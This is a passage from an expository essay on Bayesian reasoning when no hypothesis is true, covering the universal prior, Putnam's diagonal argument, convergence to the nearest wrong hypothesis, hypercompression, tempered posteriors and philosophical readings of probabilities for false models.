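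If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, no threshold works. Even if the weight is positive, the designer doesn't know it and has to guess how low to set the threshold. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten simulated slot machines that exploded if a payout was too high. The true payout rule was one of 1,024 that the agent considered equally likely at the start, so the truth was guaranteed to be among its hypotheses. The filter rejected almost every action at very low thresholds and allowed frequent explosions at high ones. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether partial theories could be enough, without a single theory in the set that models everything correctly.

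### The argument from intelligibility

All these results assume that the truth has positive weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an "establishment view" among Bayesians that such an assumption can have no absolute justification. On this view, rationality requires coherence and updating by Bayes' rule, but every prior carries assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

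*Reflective Bayesianism* contains an attempt to do better, which Demski offers as the most charitable version of the belief in realizability. It starts from the idea that the universe is intelligible. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Anything real has a complete description of a certain kind.
2. My hypothesis space contains every description of that kind, each with positive prior weight.
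3. Therefore the true description has positive prior weight.

Demski gives three versions of premise 1 and leaves premise 2 implicit.

The narrowest version is computationalism, which holds that everything real is computable, so it is enough to consider every computer program. A program may still be unable to predict every observation. The record of a fair coin's flips almost certainly follows no program, although a very short program can compute the probability of each outcome. There is some physical evidence for this version. Leike points out that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate, and repeats the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that, as far as he knows, nature does not share statisticians'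 computational limits.

The second version requires only a description in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. This allows for some uncomputable physics. For example, the nth observation in a world might be 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. Set theory can define this sequence, but no computer could generate it, because Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

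The third version, mathematicalism, is the view that everything real can be described mathematically, though perhaps not within any one system of axioms. Demski includes it because of Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. In a world where the nth observation is 1 exactly when the nth sentence of set theory is true, set theory could not define the sequence of observations, but a richer language could.

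Premise 1 becomes easier to accept with each version, but premise 2 becomes harder. One can list all programs and give the nth a weight of 1/2ⁿ. One can also list the definitions in set theory, but many of them make predictions that no computer could work out. Under mathematicalism there is no final list to put weights on, because any formal language for writing down hypotheses leaves out its own truth predicate (the rule that separates its true sentences from its false ones). The version of premise 1 most likely to be true therefore gives the least support to realizability.

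Demski used to accept mathematicalism, since it was hard to see what denying it could mean, and denying it felt like giving up. Demski now thinks that if the universe is mathematical, this is a contingent fact. The usefulness of mathematics in science is strong evidence that the universe is mathematical, but no law requires it to be.

A Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses are all mathematical is certain before any observation that the world is mathematical, so the success of physics cannot make the reasoner more confident of it. To learn it from experience, the reasoner would have to start with some probability that the world is not mathematical. But a hypothesis is a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences, and such a rule is a mathematical object, so it is unclear what the alternative hypothesis would be.

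A commenter on the essay similarly asked what a non-mathematical universe could look like if it resembled ours at all, using "mathematical" to mean describable by a formal system. The commenter argued that there is surely some precise way the universe is, and that a precise system that supports logical inference could surely describe it. Demski answered that being unable to picture an alternative is no argument that the universe is mathematical, and suggested one. Suppose ZFC is the true foundation of mathematics and has a "standard model", the structure that its axioms are about. The universe might be something that is not an element of that structure, such as the structure itself or the truth predicate for ZFC. The same could happen with a formal system that captured everything human mathematicians do. Demski was not confident that this was the right way to think about it, and suspected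 that something in the discussion was confused.

Others in the thread proposed more familiar candidates, including conscious experience and the passage of time. Someone objected that mathematics already describes time satisfactorily, and the reply was that it does so only if you accept time working like space.

One reply in the thread was that for every formal system there is another that describes it. This may well be right, but it is not enough, because the argument depends on a single hypothesis space that contains the truth and is fixed before the evidence comes in. A series of systems in which each describes the one before it need not include one that describes them all.

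### A prior that is one of its own hypotheses

Computationalism at least leads to a definite prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later. The universal prior gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. (Each program counts once, at the point where it has printed x.) The programs run on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. In other words, M(x) is the probability that the computer's output will begin with x if coin flips supply its program. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million, so simple patterns get most of the weight.

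The universal prior is also a mixture:

M(x) = Σ wᵢ × νᵢ(x)

Here the νᵢ are the hypotheses, and each weight wᵢ is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for νᵢ. The equality holds up to a constant factor or, with suitable weights, exactly. The νᵢ meet a looser standard than the strict definition of a hypothesis in two ways. First, the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations may add up to less than the probability of the sequence, because a program can print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Second, a computer only has to produce estimates that rise towards νᵢ(x), and there may be no way to compute how close they are.

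M meets this looser standard too. We can estimate M(x) by running all programs, giving each a little time in turn, and adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total when a program p prints something that begins with x. The total rises towards M(x) and never passes it. M is therefore one of the νᵢ and has a positive weight in its own sum. By the log-loss bound, no other νᵢ can ever beat M by more than the constant ln(1/wᵢ). In this sense, "the best prior is already one of my hypotheses" is true of someone who reasons with M.

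A prior can be one of its own hypotheses even when the truth is not. The observer with three coins could add their own mixture as a fourth hypothesis and give all four a weight of 1/4. The three coins would contribute three quarters of the old mixture and the fourth hypothesis would contribute the other quarter, so the new mixture would equal the old one. The observer's prior would then be among their hypotheses, but every forecast would be the same as before and a coin with a bias of 0.6 would still be missing. M is valuable because its class is broad. If the observations follow a program of 100 bits, for instance, someone who guesses with M will be wrong at most about 100 times.

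M is also not the only prior with these properties. A different universal computer gives a different M, and each stays within a constant of the other, but Leike warns that the constant can be large. Sterkenburg adds that for any two such priors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. A prior is "best" here if no other can beat it by more than a constant, and many priors that disagree with one another meet this standard.

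The price of all this is that no computer can calculate M. The running total never reveals how much is still to come, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may yet print x. (An agent that acts on such a prior loses even self-membership. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which plans with a version of M, is harder to compute than any environment in its own hypothesis space.)

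### Putnam's diagonal argument

No construction can avoid this limitation, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 while criticizing Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's restatement, a universal predictor should eventually pick up every computable pattern and should itself be computable. Putnam's argument proves that no predictor can do both.

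For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, one calculates the probability that the predictor gives to each symbol and picks a symbol whose probability is at most 1/2. Suppose ties go to heads. The observer with three coins starts by giving each side 1/2, so the first flip is heads. The observer then gives heads 7/12, so the second flip is tails, which brings the observer back to 1/2. The sequence alternates between heads and tails forever, and the observer never gives the side that comes up next a probability above 1/2.

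The defeating sequence is computable because the predictor is. A program can generate it by running the predictor at each step and printing a symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's log loss is then at least 0.69 nats at every step, while the hypothesis that this exact sequence will occur has zero loss.

For a Bayesian predictor, the log-loss bound then shows that the sequence was missing from the hypothesis space. If the sequence had any positive prior weight w, the mixture's cumulative loss could never fall more than ln(1/w) nats behind. But the mixture falls behind by 0.69 nats per step, so it eventually passes any such limit.

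The argument from intelligibility therefore fails, even in its computational version, for any reasoner that runs on a computer. If the world is computable, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is false because the reasoner's hypothesis space is missing some computable worlds. The actual world may not be one of the missing worlds, but the reasoner needs some other reason to think so.

There are only countably many computable hypotheses, so an average of them all exists and covers every computable law. But no program can list exactly those programs that finish their calculations on every input, so the average is uncomputable and falls outside the class of computable hypotheses. Solomonoff and Levin's looser standard also admits programs that never finish on some inputs, which makes a list possible and puts the average in the same class as the hypotheses it combines.

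Approximating M does not fully solve the problem either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves like M in the long run. It concludes that, without a principled way to choose the universal computer, Solomonoff's method either depends arbitrarily on the choice of language or is too uncomputable to guide science.

A computable prior can still cover many laws. One example in Leike's thesis is the speed prior, which divides each program's contribution to the probability of a sequence by the time the program takes to print it. Its short-term forecasts become accurate, except in a vanishing fraction of cases, for any law whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length). Putnam's construction also defeats this prior, but only with a sequence that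 takes longer than polynomial time to compute.

### Hypotheses as competing experts

The proof of the log-loss bound does not assume that h is true, so the bound holds for every hypothesis with positive weight and for every sequence, whatever produced it. In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant use this to suggest reading a prior's hypotheses as experts whose weights measure how much the reasoner trusts them. An expert who forecasts better than the reasoner gains trust, and the reasoner comes to copy that expert before falling more than ln(1/w) behind.

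On this reading, someone who uses the universal prior need not think that the world is computable. Demski and Garrabrant say that the prior's assumption is that all algorithms are computable. Demski makes the same point in *Reflective Bayesianism*, describing Solomonoff's method as a search for the best way to predict the universe with a computer, which is computable even if the universe is not.

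Sterkenburg compares the idea to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it will succeed if any method does. The analogous claim for the universal prior would be that whenever some computable predictor's forecasts converge on the actual sequence, the mixture's forecasts do too. Sterkenburg says this is too strong to hold for every sequence, although the bound on total log loss comes close. Putnam's argument also poses a problem here, because if people can use only computable methods, they cannot use a mixture that competes with all of them.

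The expert reading does explain some successes that realizability cannot. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number r, which puts its law outside the universal prior's class. The class does contain coins whose biases are fractions arbitrarily close to r. If r is near 1/2, forecasting with a fraction that differs from it by 0.001 adds about two millionths of a nat to the expected loss per flip. The universal prior's total loss can exceed that forecaster's by at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible per flip as the flips go on. Since a closer fraction is always available, the prior's average extra loss goes to zero.

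In other worlds the bound guarantees very little. Some sequences follow a definite but uncomputable rule, and no computable predictor can distinguish them from fair coin flips. A reasoner who knew the rule would lose nothing on such a sequence, but even the best expert loses about 0.69 nats per prediction in the long run. That is no better than forecasting 1/2 every time, so a reasoner gains nothing by matching that expert.

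The bound also covers only forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant write that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability, because all existing results about its actions assume realizability.

### Kosoy's charge of dogmatism

Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that Bayesians unavoidably make a claim about the world. Any probability distribution that a reasoner can work with has limited computational complexity, because the reasoner does. Averaging several such distributions gives another with limited complexity. In Kosoy's words, Bayesian agents therefore have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and they hold it with probability one. This belief is false, so it is unsurprising when they run into trouble.

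The coin with the uncomputable bias r shows that this is literally true. Its long-run frequency of heads is almost certainly r. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many exact values of that frequency, so for almost every such r, the universal prior gives probability zero to the frequency being r. Its forecasts of the next flip can still be excellent, because no finite number of flips can reveal the exact frequency. But its probabilities for the infinite future never merge with the true ones.

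A richer prior would not remove this kind of certainty. Leike cites a proof by Daniil Ryabko that no single distribution merges in the full sense with every possible coin. So for almost every bias, any prior starts with a false certainty about the long-run frequency, even though the laws in question describe only coin flips.

Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others can be anything, perhaps uncomputable. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the other bits too. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis that predicts the zeros and leaves the other bits open.

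The universal prior does better on this example than the charge implies. Leike reports a theorem by Tor Lattimore and colleagues about sequences in which a computable rule fixes some of the bits. If one rescales M so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits always sum to one, its forecasts of the fixed bits converge to the correct values, however complicated the rest of the sequence is. Without the rescaling, M can fail, and Wyeth and Hutter give a simple case in which every second bit repeats the one before it. They think the positive result is unlikely to extend to rules that involve chance, though the question is open.

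These results concern a prior that no computer can calculate. Kosoy's charge is about distributions that a reasoner can work with, and it is harder to answer for those. A reasoner can reply that the mixture is only a device for making forecasts as good as those of the best available expert, and that its probabilities do not express what the reasoner believes about the world. This reply defends the use of Bayes' rule but gives up the claim that the posteriors are the reasoner's degrees of belief. Someone who holds them as degrees of belief is certain, if coherent, that one of the hypotheses is true.

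## What Bayes' rule does when every hypothesis is false

Suppose the observer with the hypotheses Low, Fair and High watches a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. All three hypotheses are false, but Bayes' rule still moves weight among them, and after enough flips nearly all of it is on Fair. If the posteriors are the observer's degrees of belief, the observer is then practically certain that the chance of heads is 1/2.

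### Convergence to the nearest hypothesis

Each head multiplies the odds of Fair against High by 2/3, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads. Each tail multiplies the odds by 2. With 60 percent heads, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

0.6 × ln(2/3) + 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.034

per flip. This is the difference between High's KL divergence from the truth (0.054) and Fair's (0.020). The same relation holds for any two hypotheses g and h that treat observations as independent, as long as the observations really are independent draws from one distribution p:

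(1/n) × ln(odds of h against g after n observations) → KL(p ‖ g) − KL(p ‖ h)

The odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, whether or not either hypothesis is true. After 1,000 flips, the expected log odds are 34, which corresponds to odds of about 6 × 10^14 to one for Fair. By chance, High is still ahead of Fair about 24 percent of the time after 100 flips and about 2 percent after 1,000.

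That argument is complete for a short list of hypotheses, but larger spaces need extra conditions. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the set of parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but may contain several values when it is not, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single value, again without assuming that the model is correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to infinite-dimensional spaces, where the speed of convergence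 depends on the size of the space and on how much prior weight lies near the best hypotheses.

More data will not help the observer with three coins. The forecasts approach 1/2 while the coin keeps landing heads 60 percent of the time, so the observer keeps losing 0.020 nats per flip. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior in a correct model of fixed size, where the prior's influence fades as the data accumulate.

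The nearest hypothesis by KL divergence may also be unsuited to the task. Suppose a machine fails on one day in 1,000. One hypothesis puts the daily chance of failure at one in a billion and another puts it at one in 100. Their divergences are 0.013 and 0.007, so Bayes' rule will eventually favour the second. Under squared error, however, the first forecasts far better, because it is off by 0.001 and the second is off by 0.009. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis gave to what happened approaches zero, so a few rare events can decide which hypothesis Bayes' rule favours. Jewson notes that, for the same reason, removing a single outlier can greatly change a Bayesian's conclusions.

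Even when the posterior concentrates in the right place, its width can be wrong. A 95 percent credible interval is a range that has a posterior probability of 0.95. If the model is correct and there are plenty of data, the interval also contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments, because the posterior's spread matches how much the best estimate varies between experiments. If the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a bell curve, now around the KL-nearest value, but its spread reflects how much the estimate would vary if the model were true.

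Suppose a clerk records each of 1,000 coin flips twice, and a statistician with a smooth prior over all biases treats the 2,000 entries as independent flips. The hypothesis nearest the truth still has the coin's real bias, so the posterior concentrates near that bias. But the posterior interval is too narrow by a factor of √2, so a 95 percent interval contains the real bias only about 83 percent of the time. With two million entries the figure would still be 83 percent, because the interval's width and the estimate's typical error shrink at the same rate.

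### Two equally wrong coins

In Demski's example from *Reflective Bayesianism*, a reasoner has two hypotheses about a fair coin, one that it lands heads with probability 1/3 and the other that it lands heads with probability 2/3. Both are 0.059 nats per flip from the truth, so both are in Berk's set.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them. Starting from equal weights, the odds after any number of flips are

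2^(heads − tails)

so the log odds move up or down by ln 2 with equal probability at every flip. This is a symmetric random walk. After n flips, its typical distance from the start is √n steps. After 10,000 flips one side typically leads by 100, and the odds for the hypothesis on that side are 2^100, or about 10^30 to one. The coin has provided no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

| Flips | Typical odds for the leader | Chance that neither hypothesis is above 99 percent | Expected extra loss from using one hypothesis throughout | Expected extra loss of the Bayesian mixture |
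|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^3 | 52% | 5.9 nats | 3.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 10^30 | 5.6% | 589 nats | 562 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10^301 | 0.6% | 58,900 nats | 58,600 nats |

The losses in the table are relative to those of someone who forecasts 1/2 every time, either because they know the coin is fair or because they keep the weights equal.

With probability 1 the walk returns to zero infinitely often, so the reasoner keeps switching between the two hypotheses forever. But once the odds have reached 2^100, there is a 50% chance that they will take more than about 22,000 further flips to become even again. In the meantime the reasoner is sure of something false and may act on it. Someone convinced of the 2/3 hypothesis would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. They would expect to gain nearly 7 cents per ticket but would lose 10 cents on average.

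The log-loss bound still holds. Each hypothesis began with a weight of 1/2, so the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But by the 10,000th flip, both hypotheses have lost hundreds of nats more than the fair coin, and so has the mixture. The mixture does slightly better than a hypothesis fixed in advance because it gives more weight to whichever one has fit the flips better so far. That advantage grows only like √n, so it shrinks toward zero per flip, and the mixture's average excess loss over the fair coin approaches 0.059 nats per flip.

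Demski writes that a simple Bayesian believes such endless switching is possible, whereas a reflective Bayesian, who thinks one hypothesis must be best, does not. The reasoner's own prior also implies that the switching will stop. If either hypothesis were true, the log odds would drift towards it at 0.23 nats per flip, and the two hypotheses would be tied only twice more, on average, ever. With a fair coin, they are tied about 80 times in the first 10,000 flips. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) analyse the same situation with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8 and treat the repeated ties as a symptom of misspecification. The posterior usually looks settled at any one moment, so the ties can be seen only by looking at its history.

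An even plainer symptom is that the reasoner's prior gave a probability of less than 10^−190 to a result that a fair coin almost always produces, a share of heads between 48 and 52 percent in 10,000 flips. Bayes' rule makes no use of this, because a posterior depends only on how well the hypotheses did relative to one another, and these two predicted the flips equally badly. Demski says that the reasoner would do better with either of two non-Bayesian updates, converging to an even split or, better still, adding "fair coin" to its hypotheses.

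### Near ties in practice

Bayes' rule can also strongly favor the worse of two false hypotheses when they are not exactly tied. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) considered a fair coin and two hypotheses about its probability of heads, 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth, and Bayes' rule eventually favors it. After 1,000 tosses, however, the worse hypothesis has a posterior above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of data sets, and the chance of this stays above 1 percent from 36 tosses to 11,611. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens because one hypothesis is too low and the other too high. If the hypotheses are instead 0.4 and 0.42, Bayes' rule favors the better one without such reversals.

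Yang and Zhu were studying evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian calculation of such a tree, for five species of great ape, gave it a posterior of 0.9999 from 739 sites in the genome. Biologists have since analysed thousands of data sets this way, and posteriors of 100 percent are so common that many papers print only the lower ones. Some of this confidence must be spurious, since different assumptions about how sequences evolve can yield conflicting trees from the same data, each with very high support. Yang and Zhu suggest that competition between almost equally wrong models is a major cause. They show that this overconfidence also occurs when the models have free parameters to fit, which the two coin hypotheses do not.

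*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large difference between the models.

Huggins and Miller (2023) propose drawing many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, computing a posterior for each and averaging the results. Applied to Demski's reasoner after 10,000 flips with a lead of 100 heads, this would give the 2/3 hypothesis a probability of about 0.84, because about 84 percent of the resampled data sets would also have more heads than tails. That is still too confident for a fair coin, but much less so than odds of 10^30 to one.

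### Blocks that double in length

Demski's reasoner could avoid this problem by including every bias between 0 and 1 among its hypotheses. With a uniform prior over biases, its probability of heads on the next flip, after k heads in n flips, is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which is also Carnap's method with λ = 2. The probability converges to 1/2 on a fair coin, and also on a strict alternation of heads and tails, where 1/2 is the best forecast available from a fixed bias.

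On other sequences it never settles. One example is a record of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3 at the end of every block of heads. By the end of the next block of tails that probability has fallen to about 1/3 (0.35 after 15 flips, 0.34 after 63, and closer still after that). As a result, the rule gives the wrong side the higher probability for about the first third of each block.

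The posterior is highly concentrated throughout. After a million flips, nearly all of its probability lies within about a thousandth of 2/3 or 1/3, depending on which kind of block has just ended. Berk's theorem does not cover this case because no single distribution produces the flips. The bias that best fits the flips so far keeps changing, so weak realizability fails even though the hypothesis space contains every possible bias.

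Averaging can't solve the forecaster's problem here, although it did with the two coins. A constant forecast of 1/2 loses 0.69 nats per flip, and Laplace's rule does only a little better, at about 0.64 by the end of a long block. The space contains no hypothesis in which a flip depends on the one before. A hypothesis that each flip repeats the last with probability 0.99 would lose about 0.01 nats per flip over the first million flips, because the side changes only 19 times in them.

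### A best hypothesis that loses

In all the earlier cases where the posterior failed to settle, there was no best hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed a regression problem that does have a best hypothesis, with substantial prior weight, and standard Bayesian inference still moves probability away from it.

Regression means estimating a curve that gives the average value of one quantity, y, for each value of another, x. In the usual model, y equals the height of the curve plus normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest experiment, the true curve is the flat line y = 0. For each data point, the computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks x at random between −1 and 1 and makes y pure noise. On tails, it puts the point exactly at (0, 0). The hypotheses are polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, combined with every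 possible noise variance. The prior favours low degrees, and the paper's formula gives horizontal lines more than half the prior weight.

The hypotheses make only one false assumption, that the noise is the same everywhere. The flat line, with a variance halfway between zero and that of the noisy points, is the best hypothesis in the space by every measure in the paper. It has the smallest KL divergence and the smallest squared error, and it correctly predicts its own average squared error. The difficulty with the failing machine, where the best hypothesis depended on the measure, therefore does not arise here.

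As data came in, the posterior shifted to polynomials of higher and higher degree, and its average curve swung up and down between the noisy points. The same method performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), even though those points made up about half the data and lay exactly on the curve that the method was supposed to find.

The main experiment replaced the polynomials with up to 50 input variables, of which only the first four had any effect on y. Up to about 100 data points, the average squared error of standard Bayesian inference was around three times that of the best hypothesis, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual ones. When the noise really was constant, the method did excellently, and allowing 100 variables instead of 50 made no difference. With the misspecified model, the same change made the error fall much more slowly as data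 accumulated.

### Hypercompression

The log-loss bound applies to this experiment too, so the mixture can't fall far behind the flat line. On the run that Grünwald and van Ommen report in detail, the mixture had a lower total log loss than the best hypothesis until about the 100th data point. They call this hypercompression, because a forecaster with a lower log loss can compress the data into a shorter code.

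A mixture of hypotheses can make predictions that none of its members can make. Each hypothesis has to use one noise variance for all x, and the best compromise for the flat line is much too large at x = 0. A wiggly curve can pass close to the noisy points already observed, so it can use a smaller variance. This greatly improves its predictions at x = 0, where half of all future points will fall. At other values of x the curve is in the wrong place, but the posterior contains many curves that disagree there, and averaging them makes the prediction more spread out again. The mixture therefore imitates noise that varies with x, which no single hypothesis can do. Its gain at x = 0 outweighs its loss elsewhere, even though each curve in it is a bad hypothesis on its own.

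This would be very unlikely if the model were correct. If h is the true hypothesis, the expected value of mixture(x) / h(x) over the sequences h might produce is at most 1, so the probability that the mixture beats h by K nats or more is at most e^(−K). By a version of this inequality, a lead as large as the mixture's after about 90 data points had a prior probability below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion.

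Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when some average of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis, and benign otherwise. They argue that if the data are independent and the prior puts enough weight near the best hypothesis, only bad misspecification can keep the posterior away from that hypothesis. But it doesn't always do so. For the coin with a bias of 0.6, a mixture of 60 percent Fair and 40 percent High gives exactly the true bias, so the misspecification is bad, but the posterior still converges to Fair.

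If a hypothesis space contains all averages of its members, only the benign kind of misspecification can occur. For two coins, it is easy to include every bias in between. In regression, one would have to include every possible mixture of normal distributions around the curve, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

How bad this is depends on what the reasoner wants. According to the 2014 version of the paper, standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. Someone who wants to know the curve, or which variables matter, gets a confident wrong answer. The regression experiments also bear on Demski's remark that weak realizability preserves most of the theoretical consequences of realizability, because weak realizability was true in them, but for a long time the posterior did not concentrate on the best hypothesis.

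### Learning more slowly

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less influence. They raise each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

P_η(h | e) = P(e | h)^η × P(h) / Σ P(e | g)^η × P(g)

The sum runs over all hypotheses g in the space. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. It equals the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. For the clerk who wrote every flip down twice, η = 1/2 is right because it counts each flip once. Jewson points out that when a model has several parameters, a single learning rate generally can't correct the width of the posterior for all of them.

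In the regression problem, a low learning rate also changes where the posterior ends up. Let p be the truth and b the best hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis h by

h′(x) = p(x) × ( h(x) / b(x) )^η

Calculating this requires knowing p, but it explains why the method works. The factors p(x) and b(x) are the same for every h, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the ordinary posterior over the replacements is identical to the tempered posterior over the originals. The replacement for b is p itself, so tempering is equivalent to ordinary updating in a space where realizability holds, provided that the probabilities of each replacement add up to no more than 1. For the observer with three coins and a bias of 0.6, this condition holds for learning rates up to about 0.24, though lower rates slow convergence.

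The right learning rate η depends on the unknown truth, so it has to be estimated from the data. Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each candidate η. For each observation, it calculates the average loss of a forecaster who picks one hypothesis at random from the tempered posterior given the earlier data and predicts with that hypothesis alone. It then selects the η with the smallest total loss. Choosing the η whose mixture has the lowest log loss doesn't work, because that rewards hypercompression and leads back to values near 1.

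Demski's coins illustrate the difference between the two scores. When the weights are even, the mixture forecasts 1/2 and loses 0.693 nats. A forecaster who picks one of the coins at random loses 0.752 nats on average, because the coins' errors cancel only when their forecasts are averaged.

In the polynomial illustration with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat curve. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did with a correct model. This is as good as one could expect, because half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, SafeBayes was usually slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference. Several standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

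Grünwald and van Ommen call their own set-up "evilly chosen", and the evidence has other limits. They could test only finite sets of models on finite samples, and standard Bayesian inference did recover once the sample was very large. It also recovered in a second version, ridge regression, which uses all 50 variables at once instead of choosing between models. Recovery took more data when there were more variables, so they think it would never happen with infinitely many, but they did not prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that such a failure can be permanent, but for a more artificial classification problem.

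The overfitting is weaker when the easy points are near (0, 0) rather than exactly there. One widely recommended prior avoids it when half the points are easy, but not when the share is somewhat higher. Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting in real data on daily temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London, and SafeBayes did substantially better on both.

In the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that SafeBayes cannot handle some problems of misspecification. Demski's coins appear to be one. If b is the 1/3 hypothesis, the probabilities of the replacement for the 2/3 hypothesis add up to (2^η + 2^(−η)) / 2, which exceeds 1 for every positive η, so no positive learning rate meets the condition. SafeBayes also cannot find a rate by trial, because a coin picked at random from the posterior is equally bad whatever the weights are, so every learning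 rate has the same expected score. A rate of 0.4 would only reduce the typical odds after 10,000 flips from 2^100 to 2^40. Only a fixed rate of zero gives perfect forecasts, and at that rate the reasoner learns nothing from the flips. Methods that choose the weights by how well the whole mixture predicts avoid this difficulty, but they are no longer designed to find the best hypothesis.

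## Reasoning with hypotheses known to be false

Scientists often apply Bayes' rule to models that they know to be false before they have collected any data. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), the philosopher Olav Vassend gives the example of a formula for the strongest wind in a tropical storm:

Y = α × (1010 − X)^n + ε

Suppose a statistician uses a formula that relates a storm's wind speed, Y, to its lowest air pressure, X, with a random error term, ε. The statistician has to estimate the parameters α and n from data, but the formula rests on physically impossible assumptions, so no values of α and n make it true. Suppose the statistician then gives one version of the formula a probability of 0.8. Under the laws of probability, a claim known to be false has probability zero, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Vassend uses the term "interpretive problem" for the question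 of what the 0.8 means.

### Closest to the truth

Perhaps the 0.8 is the probability of a different claim, "this hypothesis is the best one on the list", which could well be true. Vassend objects that Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and this claim doesn't provide one. For the observer with the hypotheses Low, Fair and High, Fair is the nearest by KL divergence to any coin with a bias between about 0.37 and 0.63. "Fair is the best hypothesis" is therefore true of every coin in that range, so it doesn't give heads a definite probability, such as the 1/2 that Fair itself gives.

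Someone who assumes only that Fair is the best hypothesis, not that it is true, also can't treat the flips as independent. A first head suggests that the bias is in the upper part of the range. If they consider every bias from 0.37 to 0.63 equally likely, it raises the probability of a second head from 0.5 to about 0.511. They can calculate a likelihood for "Fair is the best hypothesis", but only by using a larger model of how coins behave, which may also be false.

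Vassend therefore still assigns probabilities to hypotheses but changes what those probabilities mean. On his *verisimilitude* interpretation, a probability of 0.8 for a hypothesis means an 80 percent chance that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. On the *counterfactual* interpretation, which Vassend takes from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, a hypothesis's probability is how likely it is that it would be the true one if one of those under consideration were true, although none is. To determine which would be true, Vassend looks at the possible world most like ours in which one of them is true. Since one can convert any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth into a ranking of worlds by closeness to ours, and vice versa, he concludes that the two interpretations are equivalent.

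In *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), Ilkka Niiniluoto replied that this is basically right but that the technical details need correction. The details matter, for example, when hypotheses tie. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair and has only Demski's two hypotheses, 1/3 and 2/3, which are equally far from the truth. Vassend's revised axioms give probability 1 to any hypothesis known to be at least as close to the truth as the others, so both get probability 1. The counterfactual question has no answer, because two worlds are equally close. Vassend's proposal therefore works smoothly only if one hypothesis is best, which is the weak realizability condition.

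Closeness to the truth also depends on the purpose. Suppose one straight line is off by 10 units at every pressure, while a steep line crosses the true curve but is off by 40 at the ends. An engineer designing a structure to survive storms cares about the largest error and should prefer the first line. Someone who cared only about the smallest error would prefer the second. Vassend accepts that a rational person's probabilities for false hypotheses therefore depend on that person's goals, whereas in ordinary decision theory goals affect only the value placed on outcomes.

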